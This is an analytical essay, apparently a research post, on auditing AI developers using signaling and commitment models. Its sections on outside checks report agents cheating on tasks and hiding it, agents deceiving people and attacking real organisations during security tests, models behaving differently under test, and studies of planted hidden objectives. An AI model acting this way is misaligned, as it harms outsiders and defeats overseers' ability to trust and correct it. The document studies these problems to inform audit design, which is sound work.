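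Under D1, a stricter rule from Banks and Sobel, the group should attribute the message to the type of developer that would take the greater risk to send it. A developer with an unsafe model would admit the omission if the chance of losing the sale were below 10/50, or 20%. One with a safe model would do so only if the chance were below 4%. The group should therefore conclude that the model is unsafe and refuse to buy. But if developers with safe models also valued honesty at 15, they would accept a risk of up to 34%, and under D1 the group should buy. The right response to an unexpected admission depends on how much the developer's managers care about honesty, which the group can hardly observe.

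Fudenberg and He (2017) object that most such rules don't explain how the players reached equilibrium. In their model, people play the same game many times against random opponents. Senders sometimes try unusual messages, so receivers gain some experience of them. When players also know each other's payoffs, the resulting limits on beliefs are stricter than the intuitive criterion. A hospital group that buys from five developers every few years has little chance to learn this way.

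### Auditors who cannot avoid the surprise

Denti's Theorem 1 makes these disputes irrelevant, but only because Bob can order a report that leaves out the surprising part. In Bilancini and Boncinelli's 2018 article, the published version of their hiring paper, the receiver sees either the exact message or nothing. Denti notes that the theorem fails when the receiver has only these two options.

The rigidity is harmless if the receiver doesn't look. Bilancini and Boncinelli prove that the careless outcome of their hiring example, where every worker picks the cheap school and the employer doesn't check, survives any rule about off-path beliefs. Even an invitation to look doesn't prevent this outcome. If only well-behaved senders issued one, the receiver could identify them by the invitation and wouldn't need to pay for a look, while if every sender issued one, the receiver would learn nothing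 from it.

Off-path beliefs matter again once the receiver has a reason to look. In a standard job-market model that Wolitzky presents, workers produce either 1 or 2, and employers pay what they expect a worker to produce. Suppose a year of schooling costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker 0.5. In one equilibrium, the more productive workers study for 1.5 years and the others don't study. Net of schooling costs, a more productive worker gets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, and a less productive one gets 1.

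Now suppose a worker has 1.2 years of schooling. An employer who has paid for the full transcript can't avoid seeing this. If the employer assumes that such a worker is less productive, nobody will choose 1.2 years, and the equilibrium holds. But a less productive worker could get at most 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 this way, so under the intuitive criterion the employer should conclude that the worker is productive. Productive workers would then cut their schooling, and the equilibrium fails.

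Under Denti's assumptions, the employer could instead buy a report that shows only whether the worker reached 1.5 years. A worker with 1.2 years gets the same result as a worker with none, so the employer is never surprised. At some report prices, this equilibrium then survives every rule about beliefs.

If the law requires a full audit, the user of the report is in the same position as the employer with the full transcript. The user can't save money by ignoring part of the audit, so Denti's cost assumption fails. In the lawsuit game, a plaintiff who had to read every offer could again end up in the equilibrium where everyone offers 5 because the plaintiff would be suspicious of an offer of 3.

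Suppose everyone is certain that no developer forges its test logs, and then a compulsory audit finds a forged one. The group wants to know what the forgery implies about the model. The developer may have hidden a dangerous result, or an employee may have covered up a test that nobody ran. The group can't use Bayes' rule to weigh these explanations, because it had given both a probability of zero. It was prepared to buy at a 5% chance of danger but would refuse above 9.1%, so its decision could depend on which explanation it finds more likely.

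### Alarms that never count

Bilancini and Boncinelli (2014), in *Small Noise in Signaling Selects Pooling on Minimum Signal*, remove the 0/0 problem by adding a random error to every message. The receiver could then observe any message, whatever the sender did, so Bayes' rule always applies and rules about off-path beliefs no longer restrict anything.

Theorists disagree about what senders do in that case. Bilancini and Boncinelli find that when the noise is small, the only equilibrium that survives is pooling on the cheapest message, where every type sends it. Otherwise, a sender could switch to a slightly less costly message without changing the receiver's beliefs much. Their test is demanding because it requires the same strategies to remain an equilibrium at every sufficiently low level of noise. Jeitschko and Normann (2009), in *Signaling in Deterministic and Stochastic Settings*, reach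 nearly the opposite result. In their game with noisy signals, the types separate in the only equilibrium, and laboratory subjects signalled more with noise than without it.

But noise doesn't help an auditor who is already certain that the developer complied. An auditor who flags 80% of breaches and 10% of compliant developers is eight times as likely to raise an alarm after a breach as after compliance, so each independent alarm multiplies the odds of a breach by eight. If those odds start at zero, they stay at zero. A compliant developer would trigger five false alarms in a row only once in 100,000 times, yet after five alarms, an auditor who began certain of compliance must still conclude that all five were false. Bagwell's follower ignores unfavourable reports for the same reason.

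The remedy is to allow for accidental breaches. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that a developer broke a promise by mistake, and that such a breach is as harmful and as easy to detect as any other. Of 100,000 developers, 500 have a breach and 99,500 don't. The first audit raises 400 true alarms and 9,950 false ones, so a developer with one alarm has a 3.9% chance of a breach. A second, independent audit of the flagged developers raises 320 true alarms and 995 false ones, so a developer with two alarms has a 24% chance. The group should refuse a developer when the chance is above K/(K + L) = 100/1,100, or 9.1%, which means refusing after two alarms but not after one.

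| Chance of a breach before any audit | After one alarm | After two | After three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.6% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.0% | 34% |
| 0.5% | 3.9% | 24% | 72% |

Even a group that starts with an estimate of one in 10,000 should act after a fourth alarm, which raises its estimate to 29%, but the group that starts at zero never acts because no alarm can raise its estimate.

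The damage therefore comes from certainty of compliance, not from the finding being off-path. If audits never err, a report of skipped tests at a trusted developer is off-path, but the group can readily believe it because a compliant developer would never get such a report. If audits sometimes err, the same report is on-path and Bayes' rule applies, but a group that is certain of compliance learns nothing from it.

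At a 0.5% chance of an accident, the group wouldn't choose to start auditing, because auditing each developer, and again after an alarm, would save it about 2.2 per developer but cost 5.5 in fees. But if a compulsory audit has already raised an alarm, a second audit is worth about 21, four times its fee. If the second report is clean, the chance of a breach falls back to 0.9%.

Ortoleva (2010), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, proposes a different remedy, which lets people be certain until they see evidence that is too improbable. They hold one theory and update it by Bayes' rule if the evidence's probability under that theory is above some threshold. Otherwise, they go back to all the theories they once considered, update the weights on these, and adopt the most likely one.

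Suppose the group gives 99% weight to the theory that every developer complies and 1% to the theory that 30% don't, and it reconsiders when the findings have a probability below 0.5% under the theory it holds. Under the first theory, two false alarms have a probability of 1%, so the group keeps that theory and still puts the chance of a breach at zero. Three have a probability of 0.1%, so it adopts the second theory, and its estimate that this developer broke its promises jumps to over 99%. A group that averaged the two theories from the start would have begun at 0.3% and reached 16% after two alarms, so it would have acted one alarm sooner.

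### When near-certainty is justified

The auditor may have good reason to be almost certain. In the example, each clean, independent report cuts the odds of a breach by more than three quarters. Three such reports lower a 0.5% chance to about one in 18,000, as long as the developer's conduct hasn't changed since. Two alarms then raise the chance to only about 0.4%, so the group is right to buy anyway.

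Too much doubt also leads to losses. If the true chance is 0.01% and the group assumes 0.5%, it will refuse developers after two alarms and lose about 0.9 per developer, nearly all from turning away compliant ones. If the true chance is 0.5% and the group ignores all alarms, it loses about 2.2. Acting on two alarms is therefore the better policy if the group gives the higher figure at least a 30% chance of being right.

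Someone with strong grounds for trusting a developer may also reasonably doubt the audit. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the auditor's software is faulty and flags everyone, and a 0.01% chance of a breach. After four alarms from the same software, there is about a 99% chance that it is faulty and only a 0.4% chance of a breach. A fifth run would add almost no information. A check that didn't depend on the software, such as interviewing the staff who ran the tests, could show whether the fault lay with the developer or the audit.

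## Have outside checks of AI developers found anything new?

The no-information argument applies only to someone who is certain what a check will show. In work published in 2025 and 2026, some outside tests of frontier developers found large differences between models, and outside reviewers caught mistakes in a developer's own risk report. But those reviewers still agreed with the developer's main conclusion, so their findings might not have changed a buyer's decision.

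### Tests that tell models apart

The largest differences appear in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Gray Swan writes its own tests, keeps the questions private to keep them out of training data, and publishes every result. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

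Gray Swan tested 20 models. The six rates below come from Gray Swan's pages and from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
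| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

With five repeats of 25 scenarios, each model had at least 125 runs. In 125 runs, a cheating rate of 0.8% would be one case and 4.1% about five. Luck may therefore explain some of the order among the models with the lowest rates, but not the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. The two Google models also have very different rates, so a buyer can't judge a model by its developer alone.

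These rates don't measure p, the chance that a model is unsafe, because an agent can cheat on a chore without being dangerous. But a hospital group choosing an agent to manage patient records can read them for free and might well choose differently as a result. Gray Swan's test is therefore not an audit in the sense used here, and it leaves less for a paid audit to discover.

Other testers found smaller differences. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat. The rates for the five models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.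 Asking the models wouldn't have helped much, since they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

Cheating can also spoil tests that aren't meant to measure it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without the usual safeguards. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) if it left those runs out.

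METR didn't consider any of these numbers robust. It still judged that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, but it based that judgment on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. On that question, the outside test added little to what METR could have guessed beforehand.

METR found it reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR also said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. On its own, then, Gray Swan's figure of 0.8% for a later OpenAI model could mean either that the model rarely cheats or that it hides cheating well.

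### What METR corrected in Anthropic's reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are closer to audits because the reviewers see non-public material. METR (2025) began the series in October 2025 with a review of a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, along with a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk of the model's misbehaviour leading to a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but disputed parts of the argument. METR had recorded 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for the previous model, though it hadn't checked both in the same way. Anthropic had also missed some minor misbehaviour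 in its assessment, so METR thought Anthropic might have missed more. Models can behave differently when they recognise a test, so good results in a developer's tests are weaker evidence than they appear.

Anthropic revised its report within a week of receiving METR's draft. METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic had based its main argument on bad behaviour arising from reinforcement learning, although other kinds of training could plausibly produce it too.

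In a second report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Its main evidence was a survey in which it asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with all five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

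METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that a count in Anthropic's report was inaccurate, because one of the five participants had never directly answered the question. It also objected that the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", covered both a 40% chance and a 0.1% chance. METR expected Anthropic to correct the count and recommended an option closer to "very low", such as a chance below 1%.

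METR agreed with this report's conclusion too, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It was persuaded by its own test results and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported the model automating such research. Any buyer can observe public use. Even in the sabotage review, METR said that the passages Anthropic had removed did not greatly influence its conclusions.

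A hospital group that only wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 might cause a catastrophe would have made the same decision without the two reviews. The reviews are more useful to someone deciding how far to trust Anthropic's next report. A survey that can't distinguish a 40% chance from a 0.1% chance is harmless if the model is far from the threshold, but a later model may be much closer to it.

### A surprise for government testers

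In July 2026, AISI found something unexpected while comparing two simulated computer networks on which AI agents attempt hacking challenges. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the models' full capabilities.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer who had to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

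Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These numbers aren't a reliable comparison of the two models. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe it had to go beyond its limits to solve the task.

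AISI wrote that the agents had acted deceptively "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". It had no system designed to watch the test as it ran, and found out because its general network security monitoring detected unusual traffic. In Denti's model, a receiver would have saved money by choosing a check that couldn't reveal such a surprise.

AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits it didn't reconsider soon enough. It is now restricting that access, adding live monitoring and checking past tests for similar behaviour. It also plans to have METR review the incident. Anthropic said it was conducting its own investigation, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The test could also have harmed outsiders who had no part in it, a risk that the audit fee c leaves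 out.

### An investigation that left out the company's conduct

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was running. OpenAI invited in three outside researchers from AI safety groups, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for their experiments.

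Outside researchers found that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. People had previously thought only one or two were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). When the researchers pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data. But the researchers had so many records that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

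The researchers learned a lot about the models but much less about OpenAI. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), their agreement with the company excluded assessing whether its safeguards were effective, how far the breach had spread, and whether its own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

Most of the public information about OpenAI's conduct comes from OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that the company took about a week to discover that its agents were responsible for the attack, which Hugging Face had already disclosed by then. OpenAI says it has since improved its monitoring. The outside researchers didn't check this claim either, although an audit of conduct would test claims like it.

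METR's reviews of Anthropic include some facts about the company's conduct. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, covered only 10% of activity. An automated scan for harmful incentives had failed on 4% of its training tasks, so staff did a basic check of those tasks themselves. But METR learned about the scan failures from Anthropic, and it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations with five employees.

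### Finding a flaw that someone planted

Nobody can calculate from these reviews what share of problems METR catches, because the total number of problems is unknown. Researchers get around this by planting a flaw and asking auditors to look for it.

An early example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025. They trained a language model to do whatever it predicted the automated graders used in training would score highly, including things users wouldn't want. Four teams tried to discover this hidden aim. The three with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, failed. This is consistent with deeper access making audits more accurate, but four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate for either kind of access.

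*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) shows that an auditor who can only ask questions sometimes does well. The auditor was a language model, and it examined much simpler systems that predict whether a patient will die or become dependent on care. Eight of the flaws planted in these systems each reversed the effect of one patient characteristic, such as age. The auditor looked for each of these eight flaws three times. It found seven of them every time and never found the other.

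That is 21 successes in 24 attempts, or 87.5%, slightly higher than the 80% in the running example. But the errors weren't independent. All three failures were on the same flaw, which would happen only about once in 250 times if the failures were random. A buyer who ran this auditor three times would have learned nothing from the second and third runs. An audit script found all eight flaws, so the money would have been better spent on a different method.

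The flaw that the auditor missed affected 18% of patients but shifted their predictions less than any of the other seven flaws did. Another flaw affected only 1% of patients, but the auditor always found it because it changed their predictions drastically. A developer that wanted to hide something would presumably choose a subtle flaw, so results for obvious flaws may overstate how well an auditor would detect deliberate concealment.

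Tests with planted flaws also measure only how often auditors catch a flaw. To measure the false-alarm rate, auditors have to examine sound models as well, without knowing which are which. Buyers would need both rates to put a price on an audit.

### Which reviews reach the public

Developers decide which outsiders get non-public access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 published evaluations of AI models, up to September 2026. METR did 12 of these in partnership with developers, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, with no company involvement. The list includes no models from Google or SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), although xAI has given METR some access.

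Models from Google and SpaceXAI had the two highest cheating rates in Gray Swan's table, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest. This doesn't prove that developers with worse models avoid reviewers, because Google's Gemini 4 Neon did fairly well and there are too few companies to establish a pattern. But anyone who judged the whole industry by METR's partners would see only the two companies whose models cheated least.

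A company that has allowed outside checks before can decline to allow them again. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the power to request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report, but had not done so when Mowshowitz (2026) discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Developers often have a say in what reviewers publish, too. Anthropic could have vetoed both of METR's 2026 reviews but blocked neither. The only redaction was to one minor point, which METR reworded to reveal less about the model's training. OpenAI had to approve the text of METR's GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. METR says it didn't change its conclusions in response, but it warns that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". In the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100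 quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version.

Even occasional vetoes by developers could mislead readers. Suppose reviewers examine 20 models and find serious problems in 5, and developers block 4 of those 5 reports. Only one of the 16 published reports then describes a serious problem. A hospital group that took these reports as typical would estimate the risk of a serious problem in an unaudited model at about 6% and accept the model. The true risk is 25%, and the group should refuse at one in eleven, or about 9%.

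Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way. If Anthropic had then vetoed the review, people would have known it was missing and might have drawn their own conclusions.

An unpaid reviewer also has reasons to be tactful. Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good relationships with developers, and that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and called for the kind of access given to the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US.

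### Whether staff can speak to evaluators

Reviewers who depend on a company for information also need its employees to feel able to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details.

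OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It didn't say publicly what information was involved. The researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

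A company can have good reasons to limit what employees tell outsiders, and METR accepts that developers need to protect confidential information. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, employees who aren't sure what they may share have a reason to tell an evaluator less. That would lower the hit rate most for audits of conduct, where the auditor may have no other way to learn what happened.

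## Can a binding commitment to audit replace the auditor's own reason to look?

In the running example, the hospital group pays for audits only because 1.85% of developers break their promises. A group that could bind itself to audit, whatever it expected to find, would keep auditing even if no developers broke their promises. Its audits would be worth their cost because they deter breaches, just as a speed camera can be worth its cost in a year when it photographs nobody.

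### What the promise saves

Suppose the group announces that it will audit developers at random, at a rate just above 28.6%, and refuse any developer whose audit raises an alarm. Developers were indifferent between keeping and breaking their promises at exactly 28.6%, so a slightly higher rate makes all of them comply.

In 1,000 purchases, the group pays for about 286 audits, which cost 1,430. About 29 of them raise an alarm, and refusing those developers wastes another 2,860. The total is 4,290, or about 4.3 per developer:

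cost with commitment = a(c + fK) = 0.286 × 15 = 4.3.

Without commitment, the group's expected loss was 18.5. Committing saves it about $1.4 million per purchase. The group pays for almost the same number of audits either way, so the savings come from preventing breaches.

Commitment also makes penalties more useful, because doubling the penalty F then halves the group's loss, whereas without commitment a larger penalty only lowers the audit rate.

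| Version of the example | Developers audited | Average loss without commitment | Average loss with commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 28.6% | 18.5 | 4.3 |
| Penalty doubled to 200 | 14.3% | 18.5 | 2.1 |
| Second, independent audit after every alarm | 31.7% | 10.2 | 2.1 |
| Audits that never err | 20.0% | 5.0 | 1.0 |

### Alarms that everyone knows are false

Two-thirds of the 4.3 comes from refusing developers that did nothing wrong. When every developer complies, every alarm is false, and the group knows it. After an alarm, the group can buy anyway and lose nothing, or refuse and lose 100. A group that had promised only to audit would do the audit and then buy despite an alarm. Developers would foresee this, so the audits would deter nobody. The group therefore has to commit to refusing after an alarm as well as to auditing.

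A group that acts on only half of its alarms can still deter breaches if it audits twice as many developers, but its average loss rises to 5.7.

Concern for its reputation might make the group keep its commitment. Suppose developers can see whether it acts on alarms, and would go back to breaking promises 1.85% of the time if it ever ignored one. Ignoring an alarm would save the group 100 now but cost it about 14.2 on every later purchase. The group should therefore keep acting on alarms if it expects to make more than seven further purchases and nobody knows which will be the last. A large government buyer could easily meet that condition, but a hospital group that buys a model every few years probably couldn't.

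A contract can also penalize a developer without requiring the group to refuse the purchase. Each developer could place a deposit of 100 with a third party and forfeit it to a charity after any alarm, even if the group still buys. The group would then lose only the audit fees, about 1.4 per purchase. Developers would still lose an average of 2.9 per sale to false alarms, and would presumably try to recover it through higher prices.

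Either way, the policy punishes about 29 developers in every 1,000 purchases, all of them innocent. A court or a minister might well refuse to accept this. Requiring a second, independent alarm before anyone acts cuts the number to about three, and that reduction may do more to sustain the commitment than the money it saves.

### Contracts that require an inspection nobody needs

Economists have studied the same problem in lending. Suppose a firm owes a lender 100 and has earned either 40 or 160, but only the firm knows which. The lender can pay 5 to find out. Their contract requires the firm to pay 100 or say that it can't. If it says it can't, the lender inspects the books and takes everything the firm earned. A firm that earned 160 keeps 60 if it pays and nothing if it lies, so only firms that earned 40 say they can't pay.

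Every inspection then confirms what the firm said. Once a firm has declared failure, the lender would save 5 by taking the 40 and skipping the inspection. But if firms expected this, those with 160 would also declare failure and keep 120.

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, avoids this outcome by assuming that the parties stick to their agreement. Townsend calls a contract "consistent" if people submit to verification and honour claims as they agreed beforehand. The paper offers the result as one explanation for why firms borrow through simple debt instead of promising payments that vary with how well they do.

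*Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997) drops the assumption that the principal can commit to auditing. The principal, such as a buyer, contracts with an agent who privately knows its own production cost. The contract must therefore give the principal a reason to audit as well as give the agent a reason to comply. Some agents don't comply, and the principal audits more often than it would if it could commit.

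In the hospital example, commitment hardly changes the audit rate because the developer's gain and penalty are fixed. In Khalil's model, the principal can also change the terms of the deal. If it can't commit to auditing, it requires an agent with high production costs to produce more than it would require if it knew those costs. Being unable to commit can therefore distort how much a buyer purchases as well as how often it audits.

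One way to commit to auditing is to hand the decision to somebody else. A government can publish how much it spends on tax audits, but outsiders can't verify how it divides the money between different kinds of taxpayer. If it keeps control of those details, it will be tempted to change them later. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, show that the government can do as well as if it had committed to every detail by delegating audit policy to a manager whose pay depends only on the totals that everyone can see.

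A hospital group could similarly hire a compliance manager whose bonus depends on auditing 29% of developers and cancelling the purchase after every alarm. The manager doesn't bear the loss of 100 from a false alarm, so has no reason to ignore an alarm. This works only if the group's board can't quietly overrule the manager or rewrite the bonus.

*Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017) studies a partial substitute for commitment when a principal can't commit to how often it audits. The agent reports to a mediator, who picks a contract partly at random. The principal sees the contract but not the report. By controlling how much the principal learns, the mediator can leave it uncertain enough to make auditing worthwhile.

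### Turning up is not the same as looking

All these solutions give somebody a reason to order the audit, but a commitment to pay for 286 audits doesn't guarantee that the auditor reads the logs.

Suppose the auditor's fee is 5, a careful audit costs the auditor 4, and a superficial one costs 1. An auditor who is sure that every developer complies can save 3 by doing a superficial audit and reporting "no problems found". The no-information argument now applies to the auditor instead of the client.

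As long as every developer complies, a careless auditor can produce a record of alarms that the client can't tell from a careful auditor's. Careful auditors raise false alarms for 10% of compliant developers, so too many clean reports might look suspicious, but a careless auditor can avoid this by raising an alarm for one developer in ten at random. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate are then both 10%, so a breach doesn't increase a developer's risk of a penalty, and the audits deter nothing.

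### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this problem comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit, with three visits by an auditor the factory chose and paid. The rules looked strict, since auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit a factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

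Factories reported paying about $480 for an audit, while a proper one would have cost around $800 for a typical textile plant. Some auditors apparently reported measurements they had not taken.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
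- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to these re-checks earned more, up to about $1,050, while the least accurate quarter earned $700.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked some factories that were still under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of factories there exceeded the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with about a fifth of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

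Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come simply from choosing more honest firms.

The factories also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower six months after the last audits than under the old system. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues limit those factories' influence. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution.

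Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest reports changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them, which fits the argument that a commitment must cover the response to alarms.

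The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every factory in the new system got all of them. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus mattered by itself. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit at about $7,300. They also warn that re-checkers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period.

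The design would be difficult to apply to AI. Dozens of firms were available to audit the factories, but few organisations can audit a frontier developer, so random assignment would make less difference. An AI auditor also needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in settings like this.

### Rare problems are easier to miss

Even an auditor who tries hard may become worse at finding breaches once they are rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested how rarity affects searching by asking people to find tools in images resembling X-rays of luggage. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), the share of tools that people missed rose fourfold when the proportion of images containing one fell from 50% to 1%.

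Experts have the same problem. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes a test in which radiologists read 100 breast scans, half of which showed cancer. When researchers slipped the same scans into the hospital's normal work over several months, radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers, more than twice as many as when they read the scans as one set.

The effect may be even larger for extremely rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players searching for 78 illegal items in a game found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

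*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one, but don't reliably get worse at telling targets from other things. They therefore miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms. Feedback after every image made this effect larger, perhaps because it kept confirming that nothing was there. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so publication bias may exaggerate the average.

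If a similar shift lowered an AI auditor's hit rate from 80% to 60% and its false-alarm rate from 10% to 5%, a breach would add only 15.7 to a developer's expected penalty at an audit rate of 28.6%. That is less than the 20 the developer gains from the breach, so every developer would break its promises. The group would lose about 830 per purchase, or $83 million, until it noticed.

If the group knew about the shift, it could restore deterrence by auditing just over 36% of developers. Its average loss would then be 3.6, less than before, because false alarms would add less to it. The danger is setting the rate with no margin. Auditing 40% of developers gives an average loss of 6.0 at the original error rates and deters breaches as long as the gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate stays above 50 percentage points.

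An AI audit takes weeks and involves documents and interviews, so these percentages may not apply to it. But the experiments are still a reason to measure hit rates under realistic conditions, because an auditor who finds most flaws in a test where half the models have one may find a smaller share in an industry where almost none do.

### Giving the auditor a reason to look

Making auditors liable for the breaches they miss gives them a reason to look only if breaches happen. If every developer complies, a careless auditor never misses one and never pays. Suppose 0.5% of developers break a promise by accident. A careless auditor catches 10% of these breaches and a careful one 80%, so carelessness adds 0.35 percentage points to the chance of missing one. To outweigh the $300,000 saved by being careless, the auditor would have to owe at least about $86 million for each missed breach. Few firms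 would accept that risk for a fee of $500,000.

Paying the auditor the same fee whatever the result removes a reason to please the developer, but it doesn't give the auditor a reason to work. A bonus for each alarm would mostly reward false alarms. The auditor's independence still matters. *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment* (Khalil and Lawarree, 2006) finds that if the client can't commit to auditing and an agent in the developer's position can easily corrupt the auditor, the auditor may be completely useless. In that case, even very stiff sanctions for fraud don't make auditing worthwhile.

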